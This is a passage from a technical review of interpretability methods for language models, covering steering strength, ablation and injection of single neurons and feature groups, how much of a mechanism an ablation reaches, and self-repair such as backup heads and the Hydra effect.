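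*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports the same rise and fall for personality traits. Automated graders scored answers at coefficients from 1 to 20. Most traits were strongest at low to moderate coefficients, but a minority, mostly related to formatting or style, kept getting stronger. Coherence and relevance fell steadily as the coefficient increased and approached zero at the highest values.

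Testing at only one strength can therefore make sufficient units look insufficient, because that strength may be too low or past the peak. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) proposes a two-step procedure. The experimenter first finds the highest strength they can use before the output clearly degenerates, for example because it no longer relates to the prompt or because the model puts nearly all its probability on a few tokens. They then choose the strength below that point that makes the concept most prominent while keeping the model's prediction error within a fixed limit.

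### An apparent effect of model size

Using strengths that aren't comparable across models can also create false trends. When Wu and colleagues used a raw coefficient at a fixed layer and measured the probability of the first target token, the effect grew steadily from the smallest Qwen3 model to the 14-billion-parameter one, as if the ability emerged with size. With c fixed at 1 and the layer fixed two thirds of the way through the network, the trend seemed to reverse. The share of concepts that passed was 50% and 88% in the two smallest models, and 25%, 50% and 25% in the others.

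Wu and colleagues then used some of the concepts to choose the layer and strength, and tested on the rest. Every model did best at about 80% of its depth, so two thirds of the way through had been too early for all of them. Between 71% and 100% of concepts now passed, and the effect was well above zero in every model. The estimated increase in the effect was 0.31 for each doubling of model size, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.11 to +0.73. The interval includes zero but also allows a moderate increase, so size may still matter.

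They report that correcting any one of the three choices (the units of strength, the measure, or the fixed layer and strength) removes the trend. The evidence for this is thin, because when they corrected only the measure, the slope was +0.22, with an interval from −0.02 to +0.62 that barely includes zero. But the raw coefficient clearly delivers unequal doses, whatever the true trend is.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that setting strength as a share of the stream's length doesn't guarantee equal doses either. If a large constant makes up most of one model's stream, the same c is a bigger dose relative to the part that varies with the input. Part of the effect may also come from vocabulary, because some of the sentences behind each direction contained the concept's name and the test counted that name. Leaving the name out of both the sentences and the count would be a stronger test of the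 concept.

### A complete test on single neurons

Yona and colleagues tested whether individual MLP neurons give a model access to its knowledge of particular entities. They looked in Qwen2.5-7B for one neuron for each of 200 well-known entities, mostly people and places. For each entity, they recorded neuron activity at the last token of the name in prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump". They standardized each neuron's activity using its average and standard deviation on 399 generic prompts, then ranked the neurons by the stability score described earlier (the squared average divided by the standard deviation). A neuron that averages 6 with a standard deviation of 0.5 scores 72, while one that averages 8 with a standard deviation of 4 scores 16. For 99% of the entities, the top-ranked neuron was in the first six of the model's 28 layers.

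They then multiplied the top neuron's activity by factors from 1 down to −3. They scored recall on a scale where 1 is the intact model's performance and 0 is its performance when an unfamiliar name replaces the entity's. Multiplying the Obama neuron's activity by −3 reduced recall of facts about Obama from 1.0 to 0.123, while recall of facts about Trump was 0.996. Of the 200 neurons, 131 passed a set of automatic checks, including tests for a selective loss of this kind and for the absence of a general collapse.

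Yona and colleagues describe this as evidence of necessity, but multiplying the neuron's activity by −3 does more than ablate it. If the activity is 5, zeroing it lowers it by 5, while multiplying it by −3 lowers it by 20, to −15. This strong opposite signal could reduce recall even if the network could manage without the neuron.

The Trump control is also weaker than it looks, because the Obama neuron is probably almost inactive on prompts about Trump, and multiplying near-zero activity by −3 changes almost nothing. The control therefore confirms that the neuron is selective, but doesn't show whether the opposite signal would damage only facts about Obama. Fixing the neuron's activity at −15 on prompts about Trump would test that.

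For the sufficiency test, they replaced the name with "X", as in "Who is the spouse of X?". At the position of X, they first set the activity to its average over many entities, then moved the chosen neuron to

m + α(v − m)

m is the neuron's value in that average, and v is its value when the real name is present. Yona and colleagues counted the model as correct if the answer's first token was among its five most probable next tokens. By this standard, the model correctly answered only 109 of 262 questions about the 131 selected entities even with the real name present, so they tested injection on those 109.

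| Activity at X | Correct |
|---|---|
| Average entity only | 1.8% |
| Average entity and another entity's neuron | 1.8% |
| Average entity and the right neuron | 63.3% |

The right neuron recovered 69 of the 109 answers, while the controls recovered two each. This is strong evidence that a single neuron can select an entity in this model. Using the top five neurons instead of the top one raised the number of entities that passed only from 41 to 42 of 79.

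The 63.3% applies only to entities whose neurons had already passed the suppression test and to questions the model could already answer, so it overstates how often the method would work on an entity picked at random. Amplifying the neuron was also enough to change the representation of a generic entity into one of Obama, but the experiment doesn't show that this would work from an arbitrary state.

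Yona and colleagues also chose α separately for each entity, taking the best of nine values from 1 to 200. At 200, the intervention moves the neuron 200 times as far from its average as the real name does. Trying nine values gives nine chances to succeed, but at the control's success rate of 1.8% per try, at most about 16% of questions would succeed by luck, so tuning can't account for most of the effect. They acknowledge that this tuning makes the result optimistic and recommend using a fixed α as the next step.

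The evidence is mixed on whether the neurons respond to entities or to words. The search found the same neuron for most misspellings of "Barack Obama", for FBI and its full name, and for "Paris" in several scripts. However, Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid shared a neuron, as did Troy and Helen of Troy. The names in each pair end in the same word, and the search used the last token of the name.

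The results were much weaker in other model families. In this table, an entity passed the injection test if the right answer regained at least 30% of its normal probability and did clearly better than the controls.

| Model | Passed suppression, of 200 | Also passed injection | Share of all 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 | 37.5% |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 | 11.5% |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 | 6.0% |
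| Llama 3.1 8B | 40 | 5 | 2.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 | 2.5% |

The instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B had the same top neuron as the base model for 190 of the 200 entities, which is unsurprising since it was trained from the base model. The evidence was weaker in the newer Qwen3-8B. The comparison between Obama and Trump was noisy there, so Yona and colleagues showed a cleaner one between London and Paris, which is weak evidence because they chose it after seeing the results.

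These differences help reconcile the study with Wu and colleagues' finding that fixing a highly selective neuron at a high value made the text worse without producing the concept. Wu and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, where Yona and colleagues also had less success, but not Qwen2.5-7B. The two groups also used different methods. Yona and colleagues changed the neuron only where the name would be, in a question that needed a name, and tuned the strength. Wu and colleagues looked for neurons that could bring up a concept in unrelated text. A single neuron may be enough to supply a name where the prompt needs one, but not to introduce a concept into unrelated text.

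### Amplifying one group while ablating another

Changing many units at once avoids relying on a single neuron. In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) worked with groups of SAE features in Gemma 2 2B. They ran the model on a prompt, kept the most active features at each token, and linked features in neighboring layers if their activity correlated above 0.9 across the tokens. After discarding features active on more than 1% of ordinary text, they treated each connected set as a group. Usually only two or three groups per prompt had a large effect when ablated. From these they selected groups by hand for concepts, such as China, and for relations, such as "capital of".

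The model normally answers "Beijing" when asked for the capital of China. Ablating the China group alone removed the country but left the "capital of" relation, so the model favored other capitals, with Madrid at 39%. When Deng and colleagues also amplified the Nigeria group, the answer became "Abuja". Ablating the capital group and amplifying the language group gave "Chinese", and making both swaps gave "English", the official language of Nigeria. Predicting these answers is a stricter test than predicting more words about Nigeria, because the model has to combine the amplified concept with the right relation.

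| What they swapped | Country facts | Translation | Verb forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | 96% | 75% | 48% |
| Relation | 93% | 98% | 23% |
| Both | 90% | 64% | 19% |

Each entry is the share of swaps that gave the predicted answer. For country facts, the larger Gemma 2 9B reached 93%, 97% and 92%. The method worked poorly on verbs, and no swap to "synonym", "antonym" or "past tense" succeeded when the verb stayed the same. Deng and colleagues suggest that attention heads may handle such relations. Their groups contained only residual stream features.

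They also recorded success at every strength, expressed as a share of each feature's highest observed activity.

| Strength | Country swapped | Word swapped | Country fact swapped | Language swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 87% | 75% | 17% | 3% |
| 0.10 | 96% | 51% | 60% | 35% |
| 0.20 | 54% | 9% | 67% | 94% |
| 0.40 | 15% | 0% | 93% | 98% |
| 1.00 | 18% | 3% | 63% | 2% |

Testing only at a strength of 0.40 would have led an experimenter to conclude that the model has groups for relations but hardly any for countries or words, and testing only at 0.05 would have led to nearly the opposite conclusion. Many concept groups span most of the layers, while most relation groups are in the later ones, so the same strength per feature may add up to a larger total push for a concept.

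The number of layers amplified can matter more than the scaling factor. In *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026), raising the scaling factor shifted the model's internal state almost at once and then had little further effect, whereas scaling more layers increased the shift gradually. Experimenters should report how many units and layers they amplified, as well as the scaling factor.

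Deng and colleagues reported the success rate at whichever strength worked best, which makes the results somewhat optimistic. This hardly matters for translation languages, where success was 98% at every strength from 0.25 to 0.40, but it matters more for countries, where success fell from 96% to 54% between 0.10 and 0.20.

Whole groups did better than single features. With only the most influential feature of each group, success on country facts was 83% for concepts, 83% for relations and 75% for both together. A group produces a larger total change than one feature at the same strength, so the comparison is fair only if each is tested at its own best strength. The high success rate with single features still suggests that much of the effect on country facts comes from a few features.

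The test of both swaps at once included runs with the target concept at a strength of zero, which show how much of the success came from amplifying it. In translation, success was 1% without amplifying the target word and 64% with it, so the amplified group determined the answer. For verbs, success was 15 to 16% without amplifying the target verb and only 19% with it, so most of the apparent success had another cause.

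## Coverage: how many of the relevant units the test reaches

When a behavior survives an ablation, the ablated units may be irrelevant to it, or they may belong to a larger group whose remaining units are enough to produce it. To tell these cases apart, the experimenter has to estimate what share of the group the test reached. The number of units changed is a poor guide to that share.

### Two fractions

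Suppose a model or layer has N units. A test changes the units in a set S, and the units that carry the concept form a set R. Then

intervened fraction = (units in S) / N

coverage fraction = (units in both S and R) / (units in R)

Ablating 1,310 of the 131,072 residual-stream coordinates in Llama 3 8B gives an intervened fraction of 1%. If 200 coordinates carry the concept and all of them are among the 1,310, coverage is 100%. If 10,000 coordinates carry it, coverage is at most 13.1%, even if every ablated coordinate is relevant. In either case, a random 1% of coordinates would reach about 1% of the relevant ones.

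Relevant units rarely matter equally, so defining coverage as a share of their combined causal effect is often more useful than counting units. If one unit supplies half of the effect and 50 others supply the rest, ablating that one unit covers 2% of the units but 50% of the effect. This is how ablating a tiny fraction of units can do great damage, as when removing 0.125% of units lowered language scores by 12 points.

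Papers usually report the intervened fraction. The coverage fraction has no standard name or definition in this field, and "coverage" has other meanings in machine learning. For example, *The Coverage Principle* (2025) uses the word in a theory of how a language model's initial training prepares it for later training. The closest established term is recall, the share of relevant items that a search finds. Computing recall requires a list of the relevant items, which is what the experimenter is trying to find. Experimenters can therefore only estimate coverage, except in networks built so that the relevant units are known.

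### A threshold example

Suppose 20 units carry a concept. Each adds 1 to a total when the concept is present and 0 when it is absent, and the behavior appears when the total is at least 5.

| Input | Intervention | Coverage | Total | Behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept present | None | 0% | 20 | Appears |
| Concept present | Ablate 14 units | 70% | 6 | Appears |
| Concept present | Ablate 16 units | 80% | 4 | Disappears |
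| Concept absent | None | 0% | 0 | Does not appear |
| Concept absent | Fix 2 units at 1 | 10% | 2 | Does not appear |
| Concept absent | Fix 2 units at 3 | 10% | 6 | Appears |

Ablating 14 of the 20 units has no visible effect, although all 20 contribute equally. With a threshold T and a normal total of A, ablation has a visible effect only when coverage exceeds 1 − T/A, which is 75% here. A search that ablates one unit at a time would therefore miss all 20.

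A null result from ablation is therefore weak evidence against a causal role unless coverage was high. A graded measure helps because it can show a partial loss. If the experimenter could measure the total, ablating 14 units would lower it by 70%, from 20 to 6. The monkey experiments on area LIP may be a real case of low coverage, because silencing more tissue revealed an effect that earlier studies had missed.

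Amplification can work with much lower coverage than ablation, because it can raise a unit's contribution above the normal level, while ablation can only remove the normal contribution. Two units fixed at 3 produce the behavior, though it would take five at their natural value of 1. Any other two would do the same. So if amplifying some units produces a concept but ablating them does nothing, they may still be part of the network's normal mechanism, since a test that reaches only a small part of a large group would give this result.

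The remaining units in this example keep contributing 1 each after the ablation. If they became more active in response, ablating 16 might not be enough.

### Grammar units at three set sizes

Kryvosheieva and colleagues ran the same ablation at three intervened fractions, using seven language models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters and the 67 grammatical phenomena described earlier. For each phenomenon, they ranked the residual-stream coordinates on half of the sentence pairs, set the top-ranked ones to zero, and tested the model on the other half. A model got a pair right if it gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. The table gives the average loss of accuracy in percentage points.

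| Share of units zeroed | Top-ranked units | Random units | Surplus over random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5.34 | 0.97 | 4.37 |
| 1% | 7.61 | 1.68 | 5.93 |
| 5% | 15.17 | 12.72 | 2.45 |

Ablating the top-ranked 0.5% or 1% of units did about five times as much damage as ablating random ones, which is good evidence that some of the top-ranked units matter for grammar. At 5%, it did only 1.2 times as much. Coverage can't have fallen, because the top 5% includes the top 1%. The gap shrank because going from 1% to 5% added 11.0 points of damage for random units and only 7.6 for top-ranked ones.

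A random 5% of units should include only about 5% of the units for any phenomenon, so most of the 12.72 points probably reflects general disruption. This disruption hides the specific effect of losing the grammar units, because losing them can't lower accuracy on pairs the disruption already makes the model get wrong.

A few extreme coordinates may explain why the damage from zeroing random units rises so steeply. Language models often have residual-stream coordinates with unusually large values in many layers, and zeroing one of them probably harms the model. In a 28-layer model such as Llama 3.2 3B, the chance of including a given coordinate in at least one layer is 13% for a random 0.5% of units, 25% for 1%, and 76% for 5%. Kryvosheieva and colleagues did not test this explanation.

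The localizer was about as consistent when selecting the top 5% of units as when selecting the top 1%. At 5%, the lists from separate halves of the data overlapped by 67 to 95%. The additional units evidently respond consistently to grammatical errors, but removing them does no more harm than removing random units.

The averages also hide large differences between models. At 1%, the loss was 20.91 points in Gemma 3 4B, 12.72 in Mistral 7B, between 3.9 and 5.6 in four other models, and 0.76 in DeepSeek 7B. DeepSeek may not use these units, or it may spread grammar over many more units than the test reached. Kryvosheieva and colleagues acknowledge that selecting a fixed top percentage may miss more distributed representations.

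The replacement value also matters. When the top 1% of units were set to a mean value instead of zero, the loss was 7.88 points, about the same as before. But replacing random units now caused a loss of 5.82 points, so the surplus over random units fell from 5.93 to 2.06 points. Someone who reported only the loss from the top-ranked units would have concluded that zero and mean replacement agreed.

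### Effects that keep growing

Han and colleagues repeated their test of neurons for language and reasoning in Qwen2.5-32B, using sets of four different sizes. Set sizes are given as percentages of the neurons whose estimated contribution to the task was positive, and losses are in percentage points.

| Share of neurons disrupted | Loss, same domain | Loss, other domains | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
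| 0.05% | 15.0 | 1.2 | 13.8 | 12.9 |
| 0.1% | 18.3 | 2.0 | 16.3 | 9.0 |
| 1% | 29.0 | 6.2 | 22.8 | 4.7 |
| 5% | 43.0 | 16.6 | 26.4 | 2.6 |

The difference keeps growing, so the lower-ranked neurons still have some domain-specific effect, and the top 0.1% included only some of the neurons that do. But the ratio falls, so the lower-ranked neurons are less specific. Lists for different domains also overlap more. At 0.05%, two lists shared 2.4% of the neurons that appeared in either, and at 5% they shared 10.2%. Two random 5% lists would share at most about 2.6%, so the larger sets appear to include general-purpose neurons.

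The grammar experiment had the opposite trend, which several differences between the studies could explain. Han and colleagues ranked neurons by their estimated effect on the answer, whereas Kryvosheieva and colleagues ranked coordinates by how differently they responded. Han and colleagues also used natural values from a matched prompt, which probably cause less general disruption than zeros, and compared damage across domains rather than with damage from random neurons.

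### An effect that levels off in one model

A curve that flattens after a few neurons suggests that those neurons account for most of the effect. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, report such a curve for emotions. They had Llama 3.2 3B respond to 480 short descriptions of everyday events, with instructions to reply in anger, sadness, happiness, fear, surprise or disgust. For each layer and emotion, they found a direction in the residual stream by averaging the activity for that emotion and subtracting the average over all six. They then ranked MLP neurons by how much each one added along that direction.

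On new events, the researchers zeroed the top 2 to 128 neurons in every layer at the last token of the prompt and measured the strength of the emotion's direction, summed over layers. This score fell sharply when they zeroed two or four neurons per layer, then changed little as they zeroed more. Zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. To test sufficiency, they removed the emotion instruction and added each neuron's typical emotion-specific activity. The score rose steeply at first and then leveled off.

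They also ran the test on Qwen2.5-7B and describe the result as the same pattern, but the numbers, averaged over the six emotions, look different.

| Neurons changed per layer | Score change, top neurons zeroed | Score change, random neurons zeroed | Score change, top neurons amplified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −143 | −0.3 | +51 |
| 8 | −298 | −0.8 | +102 |
| 32 | −472 | −3 | +173 |
| 128 | −632 | −10 | +235 |
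| 512 | −807 | −42 | +278 |

Each fourfold increase in the number of zeroed neurons lowered the score by another 155 to 175, so the effect grew roughly with the logarithm of the set size and hadn't leveled off by 512 neurons per layer. On an ordinary axis, a logarithmic curve looks flat because each extra neuron adds less than the one before. The first two neurons per layer lowered the score by about 72 each on average, and those ranked 257 to 512 by only 0.35 each. But that is still more than four times the effect of a random neuron, and there are 256 of them per layer. The top eight neurons per layer account for only 37% of the effect of the top 512, so they cover at most about 37% of the whole effect. Amplification did begin to level off, with the last fourfold increase adding about 44.

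The score measures internal activity, not behavior. Wang and colleagues ranked neurons by how much they write along the same directions that define the score, so part of the drop from zeroing the top ones follows from how they were chosen. The results for attention heads in Qwen are less clear. Zeroing one random head per layer lowered the score by 129, more than the 107 from zeroing the top-ranked head. With eight heads per layer, zeroing the top-ranked heads had the larger effect, lowering the score by 512, compared with 323 for random heads.

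Wang and colleagues tested behavior by amplifying an average of ten neurons or heads in each MLP or attention block. They used another language model to judge whether the replies expressed the intended emotion. In Llama, 99.65% did. In Qwen, with the added activity doubled, 66% did, ranging from 18% for anger to 100% for disgust. The Llama result shows that amplifying a small set of units can be enough to make the model express an emotion, but as in the threshold example, that set may still cover only a small share of the units that normally contribute.

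### Sweeping the size of the set

To sweep set size, the experimenter ranks the units once, on data kept separate from the test data, and ablates increasingly large sets from the top. Each set should be two to five times as large as the one before, because equal steps would leave too few small sets. At every size, they also ablate random sets of the same size and measure performance on unrelated tasks. The sweep should continue until it includes every unit of the kind under test. The score at that point is the floor, which the experimenter needs to tell whether a flat curve has reached the bottom.

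Plotting set size on a logarithmic axis makes the small sets visible. The main patterns are:

| Target score as the set grows | Random sets | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Falls early, then stays near the floor | Little effect | The top-ranked units carry most of the effect |
| Falls early, then stays well above the floor | Little effect | The ranking missed relevant units, or other units can do the same job |
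| Keeps falling | Little effect | Many units contribute, and smaller sets had low coverage |
| Stays level, then drops suddenly | Little effect | The units are redundant up to a threshold |
| Keeps falling | Damage catches up with the target set | General disruption is hiding the specific effect |

Suppose the localizer in the threshold example ranked only 10 of the 20 relevant units near the top and scattered the rest among thousands of irrelevant ones. As the set grew, the total would fall from 20 to 10 and then stay almost level while many more units were added. An experimenter who stopped there might conclude that the first 10 units were the whole mechanism, unless they knew that the floor was 0 and that half of the effect therefore remained.

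If the experimenter needs a single size, the one with the largest surplus over random sets, chosen on separate data, is a better choice than the one with the largest effect. The largest sets usually do the most damage and are the least specific. In the grammar experiment, the better choice would be 1%. That size gives the clearest evidence of a specific effect, but its coverage may still be low.

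### Faithfulness and completeness

Two measures from research on circuits can help estimate coverage. A circuit is a set of components, often with the connections between them, that supposedly performs a task. Faithfulness measures how much of the behavior remains when the experimenter keeps only the set and ablates everything else. Completeness measures how much remains when they ablate the set and keep everything else. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, define them as

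faithfulness = [m(only S) − m(none)] / [m(all) − m(none)]

completeness = [m(all but S) − m(none)] / [m(all) − m(none)]

Here m is the average score, such as a logit difference, with only the named units intact. A perfect set has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so lower completeness is better, despite the name.

In the threshold example, the results depend on whether the experimenter measures the total or only whether the behavior appears.

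| Set S | Measure | Faithfulness | Completeness | True coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 units | Total | 0.70 | 0.30 | 70% |
| 5 units | Behavior | 1 | 1 | 25% |
| 16 units | Behavior | 1 | 0 | 80% |

When the units' contributions add up, faithfulness and 1 − completeness both equal coverage. With a yes-or-no measure, five units have a faithfulness of 1, but their completeness is also 1 because the other 15 can produce the behavior without them. High faithfulness alone is therefore poor evidence of high coverage. The 16-unit set has perfect scores on both measures, a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, even though it misses a fifth of the relevant units.

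Most real measures fall between these cases. If the score rises with the total but with diminishing returns, coverage lies between 1 − completeness and faithfulness. For example, if the score is the square root of the total, a set of five of the 20 relevant units has a faithfulness of √(5/20) = 0.50 and a completeness of √(15/20) = 0.87. Its true coverage, 0.25, lies between 1 − 0.87 = 0.13 and 0.50. If the returns increase because the units reinforce one another, coverage still lies between the two values, but 1 − completeness is the larger one. A wide gap between them means that the units' contributions are not additive. These bounds can fail when there is a sharp threshold, as the 16-unit set shows.

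A stricter form of completeness checks whether the set leaves out redundant units. The experimenter removes the same units from the set and from the whole network, and checks that the behavior weakens by the same amount in both. Removing all five units from the five-unit set leaves nothing, while removing them from the network leaves 15 units that still produce the behavior, so the set fails. The number of possible removals doubles with every unit in the set, so the experimenter can usually try only a sample.

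Arora and colleagues measured both quantities in Llama 3.1 8B on subject-verb agreement. They used four simple sentence templates, with subjects such as "The athlete that the managers like", and had 300 pairs for ranking the neurons and 40 for testing. With their best ranking method, about 200 MLP neurons had almost perfect faithfulness and completeness. Coverage was therefore high, although the intervened fraction was only about 0.04% of the model's neurons. The result applies to MLP neurons and these four templates. Because the baseline ablates every MLP neuron, the comparison also excludes anything that attention heads contribute without the MLPs.

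Arora and colleagues needed about 100 times as many units when they used the coordinates of each MLP's output instead of its neurons. A neuron's output vector usually has values in many coordinates, so a few neurons can affect thousands of them. This spread probably contributes to the modest effect of the top 1% in the grammar experiment, which used residual-stream coordinates. Intervening on 1% of units can therefore give high coverage with one kind of unit and low coverage with another.

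Estimates of coverage also apply only to the prompts used. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested circuits for indirect object identification in GPT-2, keeping 5% of the connections. With one ranking method, a circuit found on sentences about two people had a faithfulness of 0.07 on sentences of the same kind and −0.62 on sentences about three people. A negative value means the circuit did worse than a fully ablated network. This circuit was poor even on its own kind of sentence, but a circuit found on another variant, labeled "filler", also dropped, from 0.18 on its own kind of sentence to −0.18 on sentences about three people. Faithfulness depends on the ablation method too, as Miller and colleagues found for three published circuits, so an experimenter should report the replacement value with any estimate of coverage.

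Comparing two localizers gives another rough estimate. If they find relevant units independently, the share of one list that also appears in the other estimates the second list's coverage. Two lists of 1,000 units that share 200 would each cover about 20% of the concept's units, which would number about 5,000. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way, by counting how many marked animals they recapture. Both localizers tend to find the units that are easiest to detect, which inflates the coverage estimate. Irrelevant units in either list can lower it.

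### Averaging over set sizes

A single set size can favor one localizer over another, so *MIB* compares them at ten sizes: 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the network's connections. A component counts as all of its outgoing connections. The benchmark measures faithfulness at each size, replacing everything outside the circuit with activity from a matched prompt, and then calculates two areas:

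- The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better.
- The integrated circuit–model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and a faithfulness of 1, and 0 is best.

CPR and CMD differ when faithfulness exceeds 1, which can happen if a circuit leaves out components that work against the right answer. CPR rewards this because it is meant to identify components that help with the task, while CMD penalizes it because a full account of the network's behavior should also include the opposing components.

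The trapezoidal rule calculates the area between neighboring sizes by multiplying the average of their two heights by the distance between them. Suppose a circuit has a faithfulness of 0 at every size up to 50% and 1 at 100%. Its CMD is 0.499 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5, or about 0.75. Random circuits did little better, scoring between 0.68 and 0.75 across the benchmark's models and tasks. The best methods scored 0.01 to 0.03 on indirect object identification.

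These averages are useful for comparing localizers but omit most of what an experimenter needs to know about coverage. Sizes from 20% to 100% make up four fifths of the range, and sizes up to 1% less than a hundredth. If one method jumps to a faithfulness of 1 at a size of 1% and another at 5%, their CMDs are 0.007 and 0.034. Both look excellent next to 0.75, although the second method needs five times as many connections. The curve itself is a better guide to coverage. Neither average includes completeness, so redundant units can go unnoticed.

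*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports on a competition run with this benchmark. Combining several rankings worked particularly well. This may be because each ranking misses units that others find. Removing components whose contribution was unstable also helped.

*MIB* includes one network trained to perform indirect object identification with a known circuit, so coverage can be measured directly. *MIB* scores each ranking by the probability that a connection in the circuit ranks above one outside it, so 0.5 is chance. The best method, which used integrated gradients, scored 0.81. Patching each connection exactly scored only 0.28, although it was among the best methods on GPT-2. *MIB* used fewer examples for exact patching because it is slow, which may explain part of the result. The paper also points out that exact patching tests each connection separately, which may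 be a poor guide to the effect of removing several at once.

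## When the rest of the network compensates

In the threshold example, the behavior survived an ablation because the remaining units kept contributing as before. A behavior can also survive because other units change in response. In language models, later units often move the output back toward what it was before the ablation, which researchers call self-repair. As a result, a unit that the model normally uses can look unnecessary.

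### Two units and their interaction

Suppose a behavior has a score of 3, and either of two units, A and B, is enough to produce it. Removing A changes nothing because B is still there, and removing B changes nothing because A is. Removing both lowers the score to 0. The interaction term measures how far the joint effect departs from the sum of the single effects:

interaction = effect(A and B) − effect(A) − effect(B)

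An effect is still the score after the intervention minus the untouched score, so the interaction here is −3 − 0 − 0 = −3. If the behavior depends on both units, removing either one or both lowers the score by 3 points. The interaction is then −3 − (−3) − (−3) = +3.

| How the units work | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0 | 0 | −3 | −3 |
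| The behavior needs both | −3 | −3 | −3 | +3 |
| A adds 2 and B adds 1 | −2 | −1 | −3 | 0 |
| A adds 3 and B cancels 2 of it | −1 | +2 | −1 | −2 |

In the last row, other units supply the remaining 2 points. Removing A costs only 1 point, because B then has nothing to cancel.

A negative interaction therefore isn't enough to identify the mechanism, but the experimenter can distinguish three possibilities by recording B's contribution with and without A. If B was active all along, its contribution stays the same when A is removed. If B was inactive until A was removed, its contribution rises from zero. If B normally works against A, its contribution rises from a negative value toward zero.

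Testing units one at a time would miss both A and B in the first row. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that a completely dormant backup can have the same activity, gradient and single-ablation effect in the intact network as an irrelevant unit. Testing every pair would solve the two-unit case, but the 131,072 residual-stream coordinates of Llama 3 8B form about 8.6 billion pairs. Pairwise tests would also miss a behavior that any one of three units can support.

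### Backup heads

The first known case came from indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used path patching to find the attention heads that affect the output directly. Three "name mover" heads copied the correct name, and two "negative" heads made the model less likely to output it. The researchers then knocked out the name movers by replacing each head's output with its average over sentences that had the same structure but three unrelated names. Other heads that normally did little copying, which the paper calls backup name movers, then copied the correct name instead.

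Gong and colleagues reran the experiment with eight documented backup heads. Removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference between the two names only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backup heads' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects, so the interaction is strongly negative.

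The two negative heads also help to hide the damage. According to *Copy Suppression* (2023), they account for 39% of the self-repair after the name movers are removed. One of them suppresses whatever token the model is about to predict, so it suppresses the name less when the name movers stop promoting it. This matches the last row of the table, whereas the backup heads are closer to the first.

### The Hydra effect

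*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found similar behavior in whole layers of a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model. The researchers compared two measures of each layer's importance on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer, with everything else fixed. The total effect is how much that logit changes when the researchers replace the layer's output and let the rest of the network respond. They took the replacements from 15 other prompts.

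In most layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because an ablation can also break later computations. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more. McGrath and colleagues named this after the Hydra, the mythical monster that grows new heads when it loses one. Late MLPs that normally lower the top answer's logit also lowered it less after an ablation. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. A layer with a direct effect of 1.0 would therefore appear to have an effect of about 0.3.

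Wang and colleagues suggested that backups might come from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. But Chinchilla has backups and was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general cause. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training sometimes breaks components by accident, which would favor networks that can work without them.

### Self-repair in ordinary text

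Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested whether self-repair occurs outside such narrow tasks and after the loss of a single head. They ablated heads one at a time in several families of models, mostly on a million tokens of ordinary text, and calculated

self-repair = change in the right token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the logit but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the network has offset the other 0.3, which is called self-repair. When heads were ablated on the 2% of tokens where each had its largest direct effect, self-repair occurred for many heads in later layers. It was usually incomplete, but it varied widely between tokens and sometimes exceeded the head's original effect, so that ablating the head raised the logit. Because of this variation, multiplying a measured effect by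 a fixed factor wouldn't correct for self-repair.

Part of the repair needs no other unit at all. Before the model computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a factor S that is proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so S falls to a smaller value S′ and everything left in the stream grows:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

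Suppose the right token has a logit of 10, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and S/S′ is 1.02. The change is 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31 rather than −0.5, so a 2% rescaling offsets almost two fifths of the loss. Rushing and Nanda give a rough estimate that rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect. The choice of ablation also matters. For one head in the small model Pythia-160M, rescaling amplified the remaining logits on 91% of tokens with resampling, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zeroing.

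A few neurons also compensated a lot by erasing less, as the late MLPs in Chinchilla did. In Llama 7B, the neuron in the last MLP that compensated most made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But different neurons compensated on different prompts. In Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked in the top ten for compensation on more than 16% of the tokens examined, so an experimenter can't list a model's repair neurons once and ablate them in every test.

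### Does the network react, or was the opposition already there?

"Repair" suggests a mechanism that detects damage. Two studies from 2026 found opposition between components in networks that nobody had damaged.

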